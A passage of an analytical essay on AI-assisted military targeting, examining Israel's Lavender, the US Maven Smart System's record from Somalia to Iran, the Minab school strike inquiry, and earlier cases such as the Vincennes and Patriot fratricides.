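B. recalled that in the first week the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 civilians for each junior militant. The army then lowered the limit to five, which made attacks difficult because a whole family at home could rule out a strike, and later raised it again. He said the software stayed the same throughout, but the number of strikes officers could approve rose and fell with the limit. On days with too few targets, he said, the army attacked people with lower scores while superiors shouted for more targets.

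This is the best evidence that command policy on what levels of confidence and civilian harm were acceptable explains the outcomes better than deference to software does. The timing also supports this explanation, since the order of 7 October came about two weeks before the army reportedly approved Lavender for general use. The officers also say the army turned to automation because it had decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target at home.

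Some strikes depended even less on an algorithm's output, because they hit "power targets", a category that people had invented years earlier. +972 Magazine describes these targets as high-rises and public buildings. The army said it had bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days, and it classed 1,329 of them as power targets. A source from earlier campaigns said that his unit had to look for towers in which it could attribute half a floor to Hamas.

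But the army needed names of targets to apply the policy. Before the war, intelligence staff could investigate a few dozen senior militants one at a time. With an allowance of 15 civilians for each target, the army would consider it lawful to kill up to 750 bystanders in attacks on 50 people, and up to 15,000 in attacks on 1,000. Software helped determine how often the army could strike on the terms its orders set. Some of Dwoskin's sources argue that automation made the looser rules possible in this sense.

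How often it did so with Lavender is uncertain, partly because the witnesses disagree about dates. E., another intelligence officer, said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the general approval came about two weeks into the war and that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking software some weeks later. If E. is right, many of these attacks took place before the army adopted the lists wholesale. The army's strike records could settle this if they show where each nomination came from.

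More witnesses probably could not establish Lavender's error rate. An officer can reliably describe what he checked and who told him to stop, but he rarely learns whether the man in the bombed house was a militant. According to The New York Times, the army routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The error rate cannot be worked out from the death toll either, because a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill 20 other people. Just Security lists several possible reasons for the high toll, including Hamas's use of tunnels under homes, changes in Israeli targeting rules and bombs with a larger blast.

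### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has added more about the technology than about the human reviews. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) used internal company information to show that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October attack. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. These company records are more reliable than recollection, but they measure computing, some of which, such as translating phone calls, may have nothing to do with targets.

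In *Seconds that save lives*, a Ynet interview from the 2026 campaign in Iran and Lebanon, Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the army's Matzpen software unit, said that headquarters, pilots and soldiers in the field now share one system with the same data. This should improve coordination, but a wrong entry would also reach all of them at once.

Dwoskin notes that South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague also raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. In October 2026, the IDF added answers to common questions to its statement and again denied that either system selects targets independently. The statement gives no figures for how many suggestions the analysts received, how long they spent on them or how many they rejected.

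## The record of the US Maven system, from Somalia to Iran

US officials and contractors have disclosed more about the Maven Smart System than Israel has about Gospel or Lavender. Most of these disclosures concern how fast the system works and how few people it needs. They have released far less about how often its targets were correct, and the few public accuracy figures date from Maven's first years.

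### From drone video to a targeting platform

The first software that Project Maven sent abroad was built only to find objects in drone video. It reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to reporting by Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller companies supplied the algorithms. One of the smaller companies, a New York start-up called Clarifai, had previously taught software to recognise wedding cakes by their concentric circles.

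Drone video was harder. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson says an object could take up as few as three pixels. Practised screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms could not. Project staff had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, but in one early case Microsoft settled for two classes, people and vehicles. A box marked "person" does not help an analyst make that distinction or decide whether the force may attack that person. Manson says the algorithms later improved.

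Maven became a targeting system largely through the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with the soldiers, officials and contractors involved. Colonel Cukor, who wanted to bring intelligence and operations together, found an ally in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the corps. They developed the software in 90-day cycles through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised everything from finding a possible target to firing live rounds at practice targets. The system gave them satellite images and other sensor data, ran detection algorithms over the data, passed requests for approval up the chain of command and stored damage assessments. The software was first used only for the find step of the targeting cycle, but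 it now had a part in all six steps.

By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson's book, which CSIS cites. A user can select a detected object on the map, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to do this work on eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. Combining the sources saves much labour, but the 179 are not necessarily independent of one another.

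Language models are the most recent addition to Maven. CSIS, whose researchers saw unpublished Palantir documents, describes one tool that answers questions about files a user has uploaded, another that provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third that lets users build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest what to do. If a model infers an enemy's plans from detections of 3,000 trucks, an analyst cannot check that inference by looking at any single truck.

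The model behind these tools may also change for reasons unrelated to its performance. Anthropic's Claude was the first to power them. In 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. If another company's model replaces Claude, analysts will have to learn again where the model tends to make mistakes.

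Maven's use has spread, though the number of users is uncertain. CSIS estimates about 80,000, based on a report of 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In late March 2026, Manson told Democracy Now! that there were more than 25,000 accounts. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote on 9 March 2026 that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget.

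### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco writes that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history. She gives no source for the larger number and does not specify whether "performance" means speed, number of targets or accuracy.

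The larger number may be a count of everyone at the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, according to *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a U.S. Air Force statistical summary from that April. The centre ran an air war with 1,801 aircraft. Its staff scheduled tankers, managed some 1,200 airspace restrictions a day, arranged leaflet drops and coordinated searches for missing aircrew. Urgent targets were a small part of the work. In 30 days the coalition flew 156 missions against "time-sensitive" targets, meaning enemy leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets, or about 28 missions a day in total.

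The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* says that the cell handling time-sensitive targets worked alongside the centre's other planners, who had a say before any attack went ahead. If the 2,000 are the whole centre, Probasco compares one artillery targeting cell with the headquarters of an air campaign. The similar numbers suggest that they are but don't prove it, since 1,966 is slightly less than "more than two thousand".

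Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, uses a different baseline. In a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the war with Iran one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. He was probably describing planning before the war, while Probasco describes attacks on fleeting targets. Still, he puts the number of people doing the old work at no more than 100, compared with Probasco's 2,000.

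Sankar also said that the software was making US service members 50 times more productive than the adversary. His example instead compares them with US planners in 2003, and it implies a gain of about 1,300 times per target. By his figures, 50 people spent 26 weeks on 1,000 targets in 2003 (1,300 person-weeks), while one person with the software spent two weeks on 2,000 targets (2 person-weeks). Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about 5 minutes per target. That might be enough time to match a weapon to a target that others had already checked, but not to find out what a building is used for.

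Whatever the right headcount for 2003, the 20 soldiers had an easier task in one respect, because they were firing at practice targets and mistaking a family's car for a target would not have killed anyone. Engineers from the software companies also worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and it is unclear whether the 20 includes them. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Maven removes a lot of clerical work, but it does not establish that 20 people can check as many real targets as 2,000 could.

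Army leaders want to go further. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets that soldiers choose and those they dismiss. Twenty people would have 72 seconds for each decision if they did nothing else and no decision needed two of them. C4ISRNET quotes a version of the goal in which the system helps "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander who made each one personally would have 3.6 seconds. Some decisions need no more than that, such as dismissing a tank that is already burning, but deciding whether to target a supposed rocket store in a town takes longer.

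An unnamed official of the geospatial agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a fivefold increase. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers, a fivefold rise in nominations left 1.9 minutes to review each one. CSIS notes that people are still responsible for validating the labels Maven's algorithms produce, and that the system makes this "quick and straightforward". A quick check suits a label like "truck", but it does not show what the truck is carrying.

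### Counting targets in Iran

A figure for "targets" can mean those that software or staff proposed, those a commander approved or those the force struck. The U.S. Air Force summary of 2003 counted these separately. The coalition's commands nominated 30,542 aimpoints, the exact spots at which weapons are aimed. One building may have several. The joint target list contained 25,240, about 17 per cent fewer, and the summary does not explain whether the aimpoints left off were wrong, unimportant or duplicates. Aircraft and missiles struck 19,898, but 15,592 of those were in support of ground troops or in "kill boxes", areas where aircrews looked for targets themselves, so many had probably never been on the list.

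The public figures for the 2026 campaign in Iran cover only the last stage. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by 31 March, the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration put the total at 11,000, Democracy Now! reported. That leaves about 10,000 for the 30 days after the first, or about 333 a day. The first day's count was about three times that average, which is consistent with a campaign that opened with targets planners had already prepared.

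*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a larger figure of 13,500 US strikes and claims that Maven supported almost all of them. The origin of the number is unclear, because the link for it leads to a Reuters story of 20 March, when the campaign was still going on. It may also count something different from the smaller figure, since a force can strike one target several times.

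The word "supported" is also vague, because a strike can count as supported by Maven even if no algorithm proposed the target. Manson describes Maven as a map that the whole force shares, and she cautions that the first day's 1,000 targets were not exclusively the work of AI. An air base that analysts had studied by hand for ten years, for example, would still appear on the map as a dot.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In 2003, the coalition struck an average of 663 aimpoints a day, or 144 excluding those in kill boxes and in support of ground troops. These figures don't refute the claim, because they are monthly averages of aimpoints rather than first-day counts of targets. But they make it hard to assess, because they show that US forces and their allies could strike hundreds of points a day long before Maven, with a great many aircraft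 and staff.

None of the Iran figures include how many nominations reviewers received or rejected. A force could have struck 11,000 targets after rejecting half of its nominations or almost none. The Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on a girls' school at Minab has to deal with the same gap for a single target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published in The Intercept on 18 November 2026, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars' data to try to compare what happened to civilians in Somalia before and after Maven reached Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. The analysis covers alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the table's deaths per strike and changes are calculated.

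| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from deadlier strikes.

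The change in how often strikes harmed civilians might be due to chance. The rates being compared are about 9 of 64 strikes (1 in 7) and about 31 of 153 (1 in 5). If the strikes were independent and the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap this large would still occur about one time in four.

Bot Mutiny reports that Shabibi acknowledges a rival explanation, which is looser rules for strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration relaxed that requirement and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Each change could have produced both more strikes and deadlier ones without any new software.

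A strike-cell analyst who had served in Afghanistan and Africa described the difference in an investigation by The Intercept, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund reproduces. He said that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five tests, such as the absence of civilians, and that the tests in Africa were fewer or weaker. He never worked out what the standard in Somalia was. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider study of Airwars' data from four countries, in which investigators also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who could authorise a strike and how much harm commanders could accept.

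The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in Joe Biden's four. Strikes fell by about three-quarters from Trump's first term to Biden's, even though Maven was expanding through the armed forces under Biden. The software may help a force find more targets, which is one of its purposes, but the number of strikes evidently depends far more on what the president permits.

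Changes in reporting may also distort the comparison between periods. Airwars relies partly on local accounts, and its totals have changed as its researchers found more material. When it began covering Somalia, it used a wider search and newly released US documents to estimate that 71 to 139 civilians had likely been killed since 2007. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had earlier estimated 10 to 58. If local reporting improved after 2017, the later period would look worse than the earlier one even if the actual harm to civilians had not changed.

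The totals are also hard to reconcile. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Common Dreams, writing during Trump's second term, gave Airwars' minimum for the whole period since 2007 as 92. Airwars must have revised its records since then or counted a broader set of allegations for the new analysis. Either could be legitimate, but a reader needs to know which happened and whether it affected both periods equally.

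Official figures are not a reliable measure of civilian casualties. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command accepted that its operations over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child who died in a strike near El Buur in April 2018. Its internal documents listed seven reports of US and allied attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. Some of these allegations may be false, but the official count is correct only if all seven are.

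Shabibi's subtitle makes the more defensible claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. This counts against citing the system's record as proof that it protects civilians, but it does not show that Maven failed to protect any. For example, if the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.70 and Maven prevented a quarter of them, the result would be about 0.52, as in the table. The result would be the same if the rules had raised the figure to 0.45 and Maven's mistakes had added the rest.

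Researchers could narrow this down by comparing strikes from the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with later ones. The rules would be roughly the same in both periods, though there might be too few strikes to detect anything but a very large effect. It would be much better to compare strikes that used Maven directly with those that didn't. The Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes used it, and Shabibi writes that even the number of such strikes is still classified.

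### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven reportedly played a part in a strike in Syria in October 2019, during the special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home from their work at an olive press, through the village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the compound. Most US sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people monitoring the operation had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

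Shabibi's account of the detection comes from Manson's book, which revealed Maven's role only in 2026. The rest comes from what Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR. Helicopters fired on the vehicle. Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation and has never released the results.

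If this account is right, the algorithm found a vehicle that people had overlooked, and an ordinary measure of detection accuracy would count that as a success. The commander then needed to know who was inside, but an algorithm that recognises vehicles has no information about that.

The military may have had other reasons for treating the vehicle as a threat. An unexplained car approaching a night raid could carry fighters, and a warning about it could save soldiers' lives. But if the software had also missed the car, Barakat would probably have driven home. Detecting more objects protects civilians only if someone can then establish what they are, and the soldiers at Barisha would have had very little time to do that.

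### What commanders and developers claim

Supporters can reply that civilians also die when information is missed. A report that a family has moved into a building is useless if it sits on a different computer from the strike plan. Cukor said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before Maven his people spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures are an impression, but Stanley's description of people carrying detections between eight or nine systems makes the general point believable. Each time someone retypes a coordinate, a mistake could lead to a strike on the wrong house, and software that transfers the coordinate automatically removes that particular risk.

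Cukor also made this case to Clarifai's leaders when some of their staff objected to the work, arguing that AI could make attacks more precise by helping people do their jobs better. He introduced Manson to other people, one of whom told her that the United States regularly makes mistakes at war. She says that many felt burdened by this and wanted better results. Palantir makes a similar claim today. Bot Mutiny quotes a company spokesperson who told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

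The most concrete success on record comes from Ukraine. After the Russian invasion of 2022, the United States used Maven's algorithms to look for Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", a phrase meant to stop short of naming targets. Manson told Democracy Now! that the Americans could identify mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one case, Ukrainian forces received the location of what the Americans had identified as a launcher and hit it 18 minutes later. Speed matters because a launcher can drive away, and its size and distinctive shape make it fairly easy to check in an image. This success is therefore good evidence for using software to find launchers, but weaker evidence for using it to target a house or a man with a phone. A single success also doesn't show how many other points of interest, if any, turned out to be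 lorries.

There is some evidence that soldiers do not simply accept Maven's output. Probasco found that soldiers noticed when an algorithm became less accurate as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. This is the opposite of automation bias, and the right way to treat a fallible machine. They could do this because they could see from the images that the labels were wrong. Having developers on hand, with a new version due within 90 days, also helped.

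### What is public about accuracy

Manson's book contains the clearest public accuracy figures. According to Bot Mutiny, the first generation of Maven's models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times below 10, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures are old and are not specific to Somalia, where the developers had gathered thousands of hours of training footage. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile conflicts. His remark suggests that the military tried out immature software where it expected mistakes to do it the least harm.

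"Detection accuracy" is also ambiguous. Precision is the share of a system's flagged items that are correct. A system that finds 30 of 100 trucks and raises no false alarms has a precision of 100 per cent, though it misses most of the trucks. Another system that finds all 100 but also labels 233 sheds and rocks as trucks has a precision of 30 per cent. Someone could describe either as "30 per cent accurate", but the first would give a reviewer an incomplete picture, while the second would give her mostly false nominations.

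The Pentagon certainly has more recent test results. Probasco reports that the company MORSE tested the algorithms continuously during development. ECS, the contractor that brought the suppliers together, mentions more than 2,000 validated models in its brochure *How AI Innovation Transformed the Battlefield* (2025). That number suggests effort, but it doesn't show how many models failed or how often the ones that passed were wrong in the field. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment, but gives figures only for speed.

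Even full access to the test results would not show how often Maven contributes to a wrong attack. That would require connecting each nomination with the evidence behind it, the reviewer's decision and what investigators later found at the site. The military may not always be able to do this. One night in February 2024, US aircraft carried out 85 strikes on Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria, and a US official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped select the targets. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military accepted that it had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence, but said it could not tell whether AI had been used in that strike.

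## What investigations of mistaken attacks found

An inquiry into a mistaken attack can fill some of the gaps in the public record of Maven. Investigators start with a destroyed building or aircraft and work back through the order, the target folder and the intelligence to find out what people knew and why nobody stopped the attack. The most important inquiry of the Maven years concerns a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which US missiles hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Pentagon has not published its report, so the public knows the findings only through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and other news organisations.

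### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026) collects reporters' findings from old satellite pictures, which show that walls went up between the school and the base some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the school's coloured walls were visible from above, and pictures from the months before the war show playground markings. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found dozens of photographs of the pupils online. The school was also tagged in a local business listing, the kind of source the analyst in the warehouse example needed.

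In 2019 at least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, this database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building more than once, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times (2026) attributes the neglect partly to the priorities of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which owns the database and had long focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

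So the wrong entry stayed uncorrected for almost seven years after someone had seen evidence against it. The rush before the war may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end, but it cannot explain the earlier delay.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises the Bloomberg investigation, in which officials said the collapse of negotiations with Iran left less time to prepare. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. Officers at US Central Command drew up the school's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The proposed target then passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Pentagon investigators found that confidence in the school's label as a military site stayed high throughout.

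Several people had therefore reviewed the target, but their reviews were not independent if they all started from the same entry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with old pictures had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Specialists can compare older and newer satellite images for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to, or whether Central Command requested the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

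Another check had mostly disappeared by then. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody on it reviewed the Minab site.

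The cuts may have prevented a check that needed little staff time. If comparing an old picture of a site with a new one takes 15 minutes, 1,000 sites take 250 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over three eight-hour days, and one person would need about 31. The 15 minutes are a guess, and a civilian-harm team has other work, but the check that would have exposed this mistake is much quicker than finding out whether a man belongs to an armed group. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the preceding year, though many of them had presumably supported it. A full team might still have missed this building, but it would have had a decent chance of picking it out because the evidence was visible from above.

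On the morning of the strike, the school heard that war had begun and started calling parents. One mother got the call at 11.08. Her husband reached the school at about 11.20, just as a missile hit, and died there with their nine-year-old daughter. A surviving teacher puts the first missile at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. A Tomahawk cruise missile has no crew above the target who might see children in the yard and stop the attack.

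Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media first reported 168 dead.

The missiles hit where they were aimed. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided weapons, and Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included both the school and the base. This pattern fits an attack in which planners treated the whole area as one compound and gave the school its own aimpoint.

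### What the US government has admitted

President Trump first said, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. Military investigators had already begun to think otherwise. Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary inquiry had reportedly found the United States responsible. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

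Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to a public admission in May, eighty days after the attack, when he told Congress that the Minab strike "correlated" with a US strike. He did not accept responsibility, and he still described the school as "an active IRGC base", which was close to the label in the database. He also said that an investigation led from outside his command was nearing its end.

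The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that Democratic senators wanted the findings within a week. That month CNN reported a delay in an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that the Pentagon planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries that story and the official reply that the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce. After the elections, an Atlantic article of 22 November still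 listed the reasons for the strike among the war's unanswered questions, according to *The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations* from Al-Manar, a channel run by Hezbollah.

Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission examined the Minab strike and a second strike, at Lamerd, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. Its 18-page report is not binding, and reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The article includes no US response to the mission. The US has continued to say publicly that the Minab strike is under investigation.

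The mission's conclusion is about whether the attack was lawful and does not settle how the mistake happened. The leaked Pentagon findings are still the best evidence of how it happened.

### What part Maven played

No public evidence shows that Maven, or any other software, chose the school by itself. The error was in the database before planning for this war began. The New York Times reported that US investigators looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, but their conclusions about each program are not public.

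Press accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Even if The Decoder is right, nobody has shown that the school was one of the targets Claude suggested.

Software can contribute to a mistake without choosing the target. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets for the campaign, so it may have moved a wrong entry up the list faster than a person would have. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. This is an error of omission, which the experiments on automation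 bias hardly measured.

Whether Maven should have raised a warning is disputed. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms let planners choose their datasets, and can flag the age of the data and prompt a further check against newer imagery. On this view, if stale data did reach the system, someone had failed to set it up properly. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says that maintaining the data and spotting flaws in the intelligence are not its job, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake.

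Both positions could be correct if the function existed but nobody had switched it on. A warning about old data might not have worked anyway, because repeated reviews of the building could have made the entry look up to date.

Palantir's denial is persuasive about the data, which the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains, but it doesn't settle what the company or the Pentagon had led users to expect. Staff who believe a program checks for outdated intelligence will check less themselves, and correcting that belief takes training and clear labelling. Everyone who has spoken about the cause has an interest in who gets blamed. The company wants to protect its product, while officials may prefer to blame software or staff cuts instead of their own review. The leaked findings spread the blame widely, which makes them somewhat more believable.

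After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. This suggests that the company thought such checks were useful and feasible, though it is not an admission of fault.

How much the tools would have helped at Minab depends on which sources they could search. A program that searched only the main database would have found the same wrong label. To find the mistake, it would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, a recent satellite picture or the public listings. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps, and a person could look into any mismatch. That would be an independent check, provided the map company had not copied its label from the same source.

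In a hypothetical test, 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong. A checking tool flags 8 of them, along with 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones, or about 50. Reviewers who spend two hours on each of the 58 flagged targets need 116 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for checking every target. However, two wrong targets remain among the 942 unflagged ones, which reviewers may now check less carefully than before. Palantir has published no such figures for its new tools.

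### Decisions in minutes

People were attacking the wrong targets with computer assistance long before Maven, and some of the official inquiries are public. These inquiries are especially useful for understanding how a machine's output related to what its operators believed.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed (*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew thought it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

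Part of the confusion came from a sailor reporting a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the airfield that the airliner had left, where it could pick up other aircraft. Another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending when his own console showed it climbing. The crew tried to check by looking for the flight in an airline timetable, but they missed it, and they sent radio warnings that brought no reply. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first regarding it as a possible threat.

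The data from Aegis were correct and readable, and nobody needed to know how the system had computed them. Fogarty thought that stress and an expected attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The displays made this easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to follow changing numbers on a small one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry's findings and recommended work on the displays.

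In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the computer in the Patriot air-defence system was wrong. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. On 2 April the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and soldiers fired on it, killing the pilot.

Patriot software classifies radar contacts by speed, flight path and other features. The UK Ministry of Defence explained in its accident summary on the Tornado (2004) that the software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were too broad for the threats Iraq could pose. Friendly aircraft can also identify themselves by answering a coded radio challenge, but the Tornado's equipment for this was probably not working and the battery lacked some of the codes. The battery's own communications equipment had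 not arrived, so its crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The ministry judged that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

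The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It described a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere.

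The crew of the Vincennes would have avoided disaster by trusting their computer, but the Patriot crews needed to distrust theirs, so a general instruction to trust computers more, or less, would have helped one group and harmed the other. Each crew needed a second piece of evidence that they could read in time. On the cruiser, this could have been an arrow marked "climbing" on the large screen. In the Tornado case, it could have been a working reply from the aircraft to the radio challenge.

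### Hours of video

Two later attacks followed hours of observation. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada watched three vehicles drive through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, where US special forces were operating. After more than three hours, helicopters attacked the vehicles, killing as many as 23 civilians.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack for the US Army that year, found that the ground commander had not understood who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video as the drone crew, reported children. The crew played this down, and a later message mentioned only an adolescent. The convoy had also turned away from the soldiers it was supposedly about to attack. McHale blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting and the command posts' failure to analyse the information they had.

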